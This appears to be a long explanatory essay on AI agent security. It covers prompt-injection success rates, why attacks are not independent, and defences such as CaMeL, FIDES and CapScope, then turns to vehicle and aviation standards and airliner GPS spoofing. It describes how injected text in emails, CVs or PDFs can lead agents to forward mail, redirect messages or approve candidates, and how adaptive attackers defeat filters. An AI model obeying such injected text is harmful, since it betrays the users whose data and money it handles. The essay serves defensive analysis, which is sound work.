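We can check this on other tests using Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). The last column is calculated from the rate per attempt, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Share of scenarios that fell | Predicted if independent |
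|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | 58% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 33% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 7% | 66% |
| Claude Mythos 5, web browsing | 29.7% | 10 | 55% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5, web browsing | 3.70% | 10 | 9% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 20% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, fixed attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 2% | 3% |

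Every row falls short of the prediction. The computer-use result for Opus 5 is the most extreme. The attacker made 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios, and about 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in 2,600 attempts at the others. A reader who took the overall rate of 0.54% as a noise rate would expect roughly one success in every 185 attempts in any scenario. An attacker who found the vulnerable scenario and kept trying at 7.5% would have a 90% chance of success within 30 attempts.

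The average overstates the danger to goals on which no attack succeeded, and understates the danger when an attacker can choose the goal. This hardly matters with random noise, because nobody directs the errors at the weakest point.

A safeguard's effect on a single attempt is also a poor measure of its protection when attempts aren't independent. In the computer-use test of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's safeguards cut the success rate for one attempt from 17.8% to 9.7%, which would nearly halve the number of accidents if these were random faults. Given 200 attempts, however, the attacker still achieved 57.1% of the goals.

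The attack success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model, whereas sensor noise doesn't increase when someone builds a better test. An earlier version of Gray Swan's program never succeeded against Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning in this setting, even with 200 attempts. Anthropic asked for a stronger attacker because that version's success rate had already fallen to 0% against the previous model, Opus 4.5. With the stronger attacker, the rate against Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 78.6%, though the model had not changed.

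For the July card, Anthropic also used a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. It contains 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models in a contest. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. The best model from another developer, Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5%, and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 ranged from 20.0% to 43.9%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

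This is a fair way to compare how models handle known attacks, but the test set is fixed, and the ranking can change on a different one. Mythos 5, another Claude model, had a rate of 2.6% on this benchmark, better than Claude Sonnet 5's 5.9%. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. But when professional testers attacked the models as they browsed the web without safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios against Mythos 5 and in only nine against Sonnet 5.

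With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, no attack succeeded against Mythos 5 or Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios. These safeguards scan incoming text and separately block dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. Their failure rates can't be multiplied, as they could for independent sensors, because an attacker can search for a text that defeats both. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several scanners combined. The result for the 129 scenarios is good evidence that the safeguards stop attacks like those in the test. It would be stronger if the testers had practised against the full set of safeguards, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they did.

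These figures also go out of date quickly. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the models that followed Opus 5, reports that resistance to prompt injection has improved again. Anthropic released the successors to those models in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Attackers will have newer methods too, so a rate from July soon stops reflecting current models or attacks.

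Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real life. The test attacker optimises directly against the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target and risks detection with every try. That is a good reason to expect fewer successes per attempt in practice. It is less reassuring if the attacker can run a copy of the agent, as the Go researchers did, because the victim can't see the failed attempts.

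Such an attacker also needs only one text that works. Anthropic notes that a single text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. If thousands of copies of one model read the same page, their failures won't be independent, just as ice can disable two sensors at once. A success rate of 0.2% might mean that each copy has a small chance of failing, or that one text in 500 works on nearly every copy. In the second case, an attacker who has found that text can compromise most of the copies on the same day. Limiting attempts doesn't stop this, which is one reason some designers restrict what an agent may do, whatever it has read.

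## Guarantees that allow any observation and limit the agent's actions

A designer who limits what an agent can do may not need to assume anything about its observations. A drone on a 10-metre tether can't fly more than 10 metres from its anchor, whatever its altimeter reads, even if someone is spoofing it. This guarantee holds for every possible observation because it only limits the drone's distance from the anchor. The drone could still hit a roof within those 10 metres.

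For an assistant that reads email, a guarantee of this kind might be:

> For every text the email could contain, the agent sends nothing to a recipient the user has not approved.

The set of errors D now includes every possible error, and the safe set S now includes many outcomes the user would dislike, such as a nonsensical message to the right person. The agent that ignores its observations and tosses a coin is an extreme case, since nothing it observes can mislead it. More useful designs let untrusted text affect some of the agent's work, but not the choices that could do the most harm.

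### Why text has no noise size

A limit on the size of the error suits an altimeter because the error can be measured from the true height, but a web page written by an attacker has no true version to compare it with. Even when an original exists, the number of changed characters is a poor measure of harm, as is the size of a pixel change. Turning "pay £100" into "pay £900" changes one character, while translating the invoice into French changes nearly every word but not the amount due.

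Another problem lies inside the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In that attack, someone types a database command into a form field meant for something like a name, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the data so that the database never treats the data as a command.

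A language model has no such separation. When a recruiter's AI assistant scores a CV, the developer's instructions and the CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words), and the model predicts the next token. A hidden instruction in the CV to approve the candidate is the same kind of input as the recruiter's request. Training can teach the model to favour the recruiter's instructions, but it doesn't enforce a boundary between those instructions and the CV. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy and that designers should use non-AI safeguards to limit what the system can do.

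Attack success rates have fallen since then. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5's largest improvement in agent safety over Opus 4.8 was in resisting prompt injection. On Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks, the success rate fell from 5.5% against Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. These results are evidence against any claim that a model without a built-in boundary between instructions and information must be easy to fool. People also receive both in the same language, and they learn to tell them apart fairly well.

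Low success rates on old attacks can mislead, however. *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) tested a recent model on selected cases from an existing benchmark, and no attack succeeded, even without a defence. On newly generated cases, 17.5% succeeded. The percentages in this test are consistent with 40 cases, which would mean seven successful attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) used an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary program code checked each reply before delivery, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks.

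So far, David C's argument is a better guide to what anyone can guarantee than to how often attacks will succeed. A model may resist nearly every attack without anyone being able to prove that it will resist the next. Attacks outside the laboratory also seem less common than the concern about them suggests. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that the security organisation OWASP still ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications in August. A low attack rate may be good enough for an assistant that recommends films, but limiting an assistant's actions is worth some inconvenience if it can empty a bank account.

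### One request through CaMeL

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), a system that limits actions in this way. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) uses the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

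1. *Plan.* A language model that sees only the user's request writes a short program, which fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there. The wording of the reminder is already in the program.
2. *Read.* A conventional piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program. It passes the email to a second language model, which has no tools and must return something in the form of an email address.
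3. *Track.* The interpreter records that the address came from the email, which is an untrusted source. The planning model sees neither the email nor the address.
4. *Check.* Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the policy for that tool, which requires a trusted recipient. If the address is one the user's policies already trust, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

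Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The instruction may influence the second model, but that model has no tools and can return only an address. The plan contains no forwarding step, and nothing in the email can add one.

A subtler attacker writes that Bob has a new address, which is really the attacker's. The second model returns that address, and the interpreter stops the message because the address is unfamiliar and came from an untrusted source. Willison proposed a two-model design in 2023, but it didn't track where values came from, so this attack would have worked against it.

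The guarantee relies on the interpreter, the policy and, when the interpreter prompts for approval, the user's judgement. It doesn't require either model to resist the attack.

CaMeL's main test was AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL also processed about 2.8 times as much text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67%, possibly from an earlier version of the experiment.

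CaMeL reduced usefulness more in later tests. On the new cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, it cut the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove suspicious text, had an attack success rate of 7.5% and completed 90%. If there were 40 cases, CaMeL let through one attack and PromptArmor three, a small difference given how many fewer tasks CaMeL completed. But PromptArmor's rate could rise if attackers adapt to it, whereas CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on how an attack is worded.

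### Design patterns and information-flow control

CaMeL is one of several designs that keep untrusted text away from important decisions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

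| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Mislead the choice, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | Change what the actions carry, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about that document false |
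| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted values by name, without seeing them | Supply a false value, such as a wrong address |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change the content that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

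Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They ask instead which useful agents can, and accept that those agents can't do arbitrary tasks.

Information-flow control is more flexible, because it attaches labels to data and checks them whenever the agent acts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another lists who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several sources is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people allowed to read all the sources may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

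Policies then state which labels each action requires. For sending a message, FIDES can require that the decision to send and the choice of recipient come from trusted data, while the message itself may contain text from the web. With this policy, a designer can prove that no text on a web page determines the recipient. The policies for a simulated bank in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) require a trusted recipient and amount for a payment, and a trusted new password for a password change. In *SPA* (2026), as in FIDES, text doesn't become trusted by passing through a model without tools, because the model's output keeps the restrictions of its input.

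Some tasks, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email requests one, can't follow a plan fixed in advance. A CaMeL plan can't change in response to what the tools return. FIDES lets the planner read the email but treats its later decisions as untrusted, so the policy may block them. A compromise is to have a second model read the email and answer only yes or no. A policy may let the agent act on that answer, because the attacker controls only one bit of information. If a plan depends on untrusted text only through three such answers, the attacker can choose between at most 2³ = 8 sequences of actions, few enough for a developer to check each one.

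FIDES controls direct flows of data but not everything an observer could infer. Tallam and Miller describe a program that reads a secret number and fetches a web page that many times. Anyone who can read the server's log can count the visits and learn the number, although the program never sent it. Costa and colleagues explain that a stricter rule would block almost any action visible to outsiders after the agent had read a secret. CaMeL's designers also found such leaks in their own system.

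### The cost in tasks and approvals

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model that is now old. Attackers achieved 152 genuine successes against an agent without protection and none against FIDES with its policy checks on. Without any attack, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

| Tasks | No policy checks | Simple agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
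| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of this loss comes from the model. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 was better at handling values hidden from it. But a better model won't recover all of the loss, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

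Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to comparing a restricted agent with one that may do anything unsupervised. Many commercial agents already ask a person to approve each consequential action. Under that rule, an ordinary agent running on o3-mini completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing approval. FIDES completed 50.1%, and the paper's own system, Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when planning, completed 59.1%. Limits of this type therefore let an agent do more by itself when its operator would otherwise insist on approvals.

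Fewer requests for approval may also be safer, since people who see too many start to accept them without reading. Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for an entire email instead of approving each action that results from it. With a to-do list of ten items, the user answers one question instead of ten. However, the user then has to spot any malicious item among the ten.

Limiting an agent's permissions can have little effect on how many tasks it completes if its work is predictable. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) tested a system called CapScope on agents that repair software. Before an agent opens any file, a model predicts the permissions the job will need from the user's request and the file names. Conventional software then locks those permissions and gives each sub-agent only its share. A sub-agent that runs tests can't edit the source code, so it can't plant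 a flaw there even if the test output contains a malicious message. Injected actions ran in 3 of 75 trials with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 under three other arrangements. Agents completed 68 of 75 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 under the other arrangements.

### What remains uncovered

These guarantees don't ensure that the agent's text is true. Costa and colleagues note that a malicious email can cause the second model to produce an empty summary. The agent then sends the summary to the right manager, who concludes that the project has no news. A summary can also carry an instruction to its human reader. In Tallam and Miller's example, a PDF contains a line telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address. If the summary repeats that line, an employee may obey it. Tallam and Miller suggest scanning the agent's output for such text, but that again relies on a filter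 that an attacker may be able to fool.

An agent can also do the wrong thing within its permissions. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into automatic checks on an agent's actions. In a simulated bank, the checks reduced the benchmark's attack success rate from about 45% to zero, but injected text still diverted payments to the user's existing payees, which is less useful to a thief than a payment to a new account. In another case, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the written policy didn't forbid. The guarantees also don't cover mistakes the model makes without an attacker, such as misunderstanding the request.

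The policy may be wrong. One attack in *NOMOS* created a calendar event because the automatic rule was weaker than the written clause it was supposed to enforce. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools will accumulate duplicated and inconsistent rules. Labels can also be wrong. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the released version of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted.

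Good rules are harder to write when an agent's actions have no fixed form. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted two such defences, one in the style of CaMeL, to an agent that types free-form commands into a command line, and neither measurably improved security. The result applies only to those adaptations, not to the original systems, but it shows that a defence based on a sound principle may not work in practice.

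Finally, these systems treat the user's request as trusted input. If the user copies text from an attacker's website into the request, the planning model may write the attacker's words into the plan. The proof is still valid, but one of its conditions no longer holds, as with the drone whose altimeter was spoofed. In some applications, context minimisation can limit the damage by deleting the request after the agent has chosen an action.

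### Attackers who know about the limits

Most tests of these systems used fixed lists of attacks, and such lists had already made weaker defences look strong. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack designed for it. Progent checks each action against a list of permissions, which a language model updates during the task. The attack was meant to get that model to allow a harmful action.

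Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The attack tailored to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, so the tailoring didn't help the attacker. Progent also reduced the share of completed tasks from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. The researchers, who develop security tools of this type, call the result preliminary. They used a small, weak model and one style of attack, and the changes that made the attack look harmless to Progent may also have made the agent less likely to follow it.

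In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test the same month, with ten defences and five main models. Their attacker saw only whether each attempt succeeded and had six rounds to improve. Against PIGuard, a filter that looks for malicious text, the attack success rate on one model rose from 0% to 28%. Defences that restrict actions generally did much better. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Another defence, DRIFT, uses a language model to judge instructions during the task. The adaptive attacker more than doubled the attack success rate against it, to between 1.5% and 9%.

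Ma and colleagues explain that rewording an attack can't defeat CaMeL as long as its policies are correct, because its checks depend on the source of the data rather than its content. They also found that, without a defence, attacks on one model succeeded 43% of the time when the user specified the whole task and 88% when the user told the agent to follow instructions in outside text. Nobody has yet shown how well these systems withstand a well-equipped attacker who uses only permitted actions.

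### The parallel with safety filters

Safety filters for machines also limit actions, whatever a learned controller proposes. GUARDIAN replaces a steering command that could take an aircraft off the runway, much as CapScope refuses a command the agent has no permission to run. In both systems, the proof holds even if the learned component is wrong or influenced by an attacker.

A filter that limits a machine's actions still depends on a rough estimate of where the machine is. GUARDIAN works only if its box of possible states contains the true one, and the safety switch for the phone network failed to act once two of its channels were corrupt. Filters for software agents can rely on records instead. CapScope looks up permissions in a table that the agent can't alter, and CaMeL's interpreter can record where a value came from because it moved the value itself. A drone has to measure its height,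 so to be safe under any observation it would need a physical limit, such as a tether or a motor too weak to do harm.

Software loses this advantage when a policy concerns facts outside the computer. An interpreter can verify that an invoice came from a supplier's email account, but not that the supplier sent it or that anyone delivered the goods. Enforcing a rule that the agent may pay only genuine invoices therefore requires reliable information about them, just as a safety filter requires a reliable sensor.

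## How standards and law divide faults from attacks

Companies that build cars and aircraft have to show that a false sensor reading is unlikely to cause an accident. They usually analyse accidental errors under one standard and deliberate ones under another, so a safety analysis can meet every requirement of its standard without considering an attacker.

### Three standards for one camera

Suppose a pedestrian is crossing the road, but a car's camera system doesn't report one. The standard that applies depends on the cause.

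| Standard | What it covers | Why the pedestrian is missing | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | A faulty chip keeps sending an old image | Failure rates, tests of backups |
| ISO 21448 | Performance limits when nothing has malfunctioned, and foreseeable misuse | Low sun dazzles a working camera | Driving data, tests of difficult scenes |
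| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity | An intruder replaces the camera's images | Analysis of threats and attack routes |

For the most dangerous hazards, ISO 26262 suggests keeping random hardware failures below one per 100 million hours. Under ISO/SAE 21434, which has no such target, engineers can rate how feasible an attack is by the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment it would take.

ISO 21448 excludes both malfunctions and cybersecurity threats. A manufacturer could therefore complete the first two analyses correctly and still sell a car that is vulnerable to the camera and LiDAR attacks described earlier. Some of those attacks are also hard to assign to any standard. If a torn poster blows onto a stop sign and the car misses the sign, that is a performance limit. If someone designed the poster to fool the car, it is an attack, even though the image may be identical. The security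 team might still overlook it, because their standard concerns the vehicle's electronics and nobody has tampered with those. ISO 26262 requires companies to keep safety and cybersecurity staff in contact, which should help if they discuss cases like this one.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes a similar division for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used for safety in certain products. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to these, and backups are one suggested method. Paragraph 5 covers "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against threats including poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

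Neither paragraph sets a numerical threshold, and backups help mainly against independent faults, as with the three-sensor vote. It is also unclear which paragraph covers an adversary who sends true reports, such as the phone owners who create poor radio conditions. Nothing is faulty in that case, and a lawyer could dispute whether the network's normal response to a true report is a vulnerability. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions on both subjects.

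As of December 2026, developers don't yet have to comply with Article 15. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that certain EU product-safety laws already cover. Machinery, such as industrial robots, will follow separate rules, which the Commission must amend to reflect the act's requirements. For aircraft, the Commission only has to take those requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules.

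The amendment did not change the wording of Article 15, but it lets a system satisfy the article's cybersecurity requirements by meeting specified conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The system must still meet Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness. Evidence about faults and evidence about attacks may therefore come from assessments under different laws.

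For examples of attacks that paragraph 5 of Article 15 might include, a developer can consult the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. NIST classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The taxonomy lists adversarial examples under "evasion" and also includes prompt injection, which Article 15 doesn't mention by name. It is a useful checklist for a threat model, but it covers only attacks, so it leaves out faults such as a sensor that drifts with age.

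### Why aircraft have a failure rate but no attack rate

Aviation has the best-known numerical limit for faults. Sassofia (2024), a training firm, gives the limit for a catastrophic failure condition as one in a billion per flight hour, on average. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this figure to an overall aim of fewer than one accident caused by system failures in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion.

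An engineer can estimate the probability of a failure condition from the failure rates of the parts, as Airbus did before flight 72. Unlike a part failure, an attack might be more likely because its consequences would be disastrous. The frequency of attacks also depends on politics, what attackers have learned and how valuable the target is. None of these is a property of the aircraft, so engineers can't determine the attack rate by testing its parts.

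In Sassofia (2023), the term "event" in the safety analysis covers gusts, lightning and bird strikes but not sabotage. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leaves even some accidental hazards out of its probability analysis. According to its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), so many things can lead to a cabin evacuation that nobody can calculate the probability of each scenario. The agency therefore exempts certain evacuation equipment from the analysis and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

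The FAA handles computer attacks in much the same way. Its proposed rule, *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), calls the agency's existing regulations, including the one behind the failure-rate analysis, "inadequate and inappropriate" for the cybersecurity weaknesses of connected aircraft. The proposal would require manufacturers to identify security risks, assess their severity and likelihood, and reduce them as necessary, but it sets no maximum number of successful attacks per hour.

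Since the Boeing 787, the FAA has imposed cybersecurity requirements separately on each new large aircraft design, issuing 68 sets from 2013 to 2022. It was still doing this in June 2026, when it set security conditions for a business jet modification, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* (2026). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) added cybersecurity to its general standards in 2020.

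A separate security analysis can still omit some attacks. The FAA's definition of an electronic attack includes malware but excludes "physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming". A manufacturer could therefore comply with both the failure rule and the proposed security rule without analysing the threat from a jammer on the ground. The proposal lists GPS data as a possible source of vulnerabilities, but the definition doesn't mention spoofing.

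### Spoofed airliners

Jamming drowns out satellite signals, so the receiver can't determine its position, while spoofing can give it a false position without any warning. Airliners now regularly encounter both.

The longest official series counts signal losses from any cause. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, uses data that aircraft recorded automatically. The rate was 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, reports a 220% rise in the number of events between 2021 and 2024. The rate per flight doubled over that period, so the database presumably included more flights by 2024.

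Figures for spoofing alone are less reliable. Reported spoofing rose 193% between 2023 and 2025, compared with 67% for jamming, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. In Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, a director at the equipment maker Honeywell attributes a figure of 6,000 spoofing events in 2024 to EASA. Reports may miss most of the interference, since monitoring data in a September presentation from ICAO (2026), the UN's aviation agency, show that pilots reported only 2.6% to 8.1% of it.

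The trend also varies by place. BB.LV's *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (2026) reports that Latvia's air traffic service recorded 379 cases of GPS interference from January to April 2026, 5% fewer than a year earlier but far more than before the war in Ukraine. EASA (2026) listed 43 regions of airspace as the main ones affected in the week to 25 November. An average rate per flight hour would overstate the risk on most routes and greatly understate it for a flight past a conflict zone.

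A false position can affect other aircraft systems as well as the map. According to IATA, the terrain warning system may give false "pull up" warnings or fail to warn of a real danger. The aircraft may also broadcast a false position to others, or lose its collision-avoidance system or its data link with controllers. EASA adds that clocks can shift and that pilots have responded to false terrain warnings with steep climbs they hadn't coordinated with air traffic control.

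Spoofing can also corrupt the backup. Many aircraft carry inertial sensors, but some systems blend the inertial position with the satellite position, so the two sources are not fully independent. EASA warns that the blended position may drift too.

Position errors can persist after a spoofing attack. The ICAO presentation includes an analysis of 397 transatlantic flights spoofed over the Black Sea. About 74% broadcast a usable position once they had left the area. About 10% (some 40 aircraft) had crossed Europe and reached oceanic airspace still reporting the lowest level of position quality, which means the position could be wrong by more than 20 nautical miles. Such a long run of bad readings would be practically impossible under a noise model with independent errors.

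Regulators don't expect the interference to stop. The *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026), by EASA and the air traffic coordinator EUROCONTROL, aims to contain the threat for at least three years while manufacturers develop better equipment. Early measures include standard phrases for pilots and controllers, monitoring tools and, by 2028, flight simulators that can reproduce interference. A new receiver standard should require equipment to recover once it leaves the affected area. Authenticated signals and antennas that resist interference will take longer.

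EASA also wants ground-based radio beacons to stay in operation, which gives crews a position source that a forged satellite signal can't alter. Under its July bulletin, airlines may stop reporting jamming that had no effect on safety, because those reports rarely contain anything new, but EASA wants reports of every spoofing event.

When EASA (2026) announced the plan in March, it emphasised that aircraft can operate safely without satellite navigation. That is reassuring about the interference so far, but IATA identifies military forces as the main source of deliberate interference, and much of it is presumably not meant to make an airliner crash. The present record is therefore poor evidence about "targeted spoofing", which the action plan mentions as a way the threat might develop. EASA monitors for jumps in position that would require an impossible speed, and a slow drift like the one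 in the simulated drone attack would not produce one.

### One analysis or two?

The main argument for analysing faults and attacks separately is that the evidence about them differs. Engineers can study faults with failure rates and service records, which become more informative as flight hours accumulate. Security evidence comes from threat models and attempted attacks, and it can lose its value as soon as someone finds a new method of attack. If a guessed attack rate were added to a measured failure rate of one in a billion, the total would look precise but consist almost entirely of the guess. Security details may also have to stay secret, whereas airlines benefit from sharing information about faults.

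However, the aircraft has one navigation system, and a false position has the same consequences whatever caused it. IATA's risk model therefore groups jamming, spoofing, solar storms and reflected signals as possible causes of the same loss of navigation performance. According to EASA's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), pilots may at first be unsure whether they have a technical malfunction or a problem affecting the wider airspace. They need a procedure that works in both cases.

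Separate teams can also undermine each other's work. A safety engineer may add a third satellite receiver, which helps with breakdowns but may not help with spoofing. A security engineer may make the system reject suspicious readings, which leaves it with fewer sensors during an ordinary fault.

It would probably be best for safety and security teams to share one list of dangerous errors but keep their methods separate. For each harmful sensor reading, the safety team would estimate how often faults produce it, and the security team would describe what an attacker needs to produce it. For the drone above the roof, the entry for an altimeter reading 0.6 m too high would give a fault rate of about once in a billion readings and state that an attacker needs a transmitter within range. If either team's part of an entry were missing, the gap would be easy to see. The FAA's proposal partly follows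 this approach, since its measure of an electronic attack is the effect on the aircraft's safety.

### Rewriting "99.9% safe under sensor noise"

The percentage in this claim has no unit. If it applies to each reading, a drone with ten readings a second would have about 36 failures an hour. If it applies to each one-hour flight, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent flights is 63%, and the permitted failure rate is still a million times the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure.

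The drone that holds its altimeter reading at 0.5 m doesn't meet the claim for a one-hour flight, because the bound on its chance of hitting the roof is about 1%. Raising the target to 0.55 m reduces the bound to about 0.07%. Its manufacturer could then write:

> A drone that holds its altimeter reading at 0.55 m has at least a 99.9% probability of staying above a flat roof throughout a one-hour flight. This assumes that one altimeter gives ten readings a second, each with a zero-mean Gaussian error whose standard deviation is at most 0.1 m. It also assumes that nobody chooses the errors and that no other part of the drone fails. The claim does not cover broken or miscalibrated altimeters, spoofing, tampering with the software, or deliberate changes to the roof or the air around the drone.

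A buyer who expects spoofing would need a separate claim, which would not contain a percentage:

> If the drone has three altimeters and uses the middle reading, an attacker who controls one of them can't bring the drone within 0.25 m of the roof. This holds for flights of any length, provided the other two altimeters are never wrong by more than 0.3 m. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that affect two or more altimeters, including a forged signal that all three accept.
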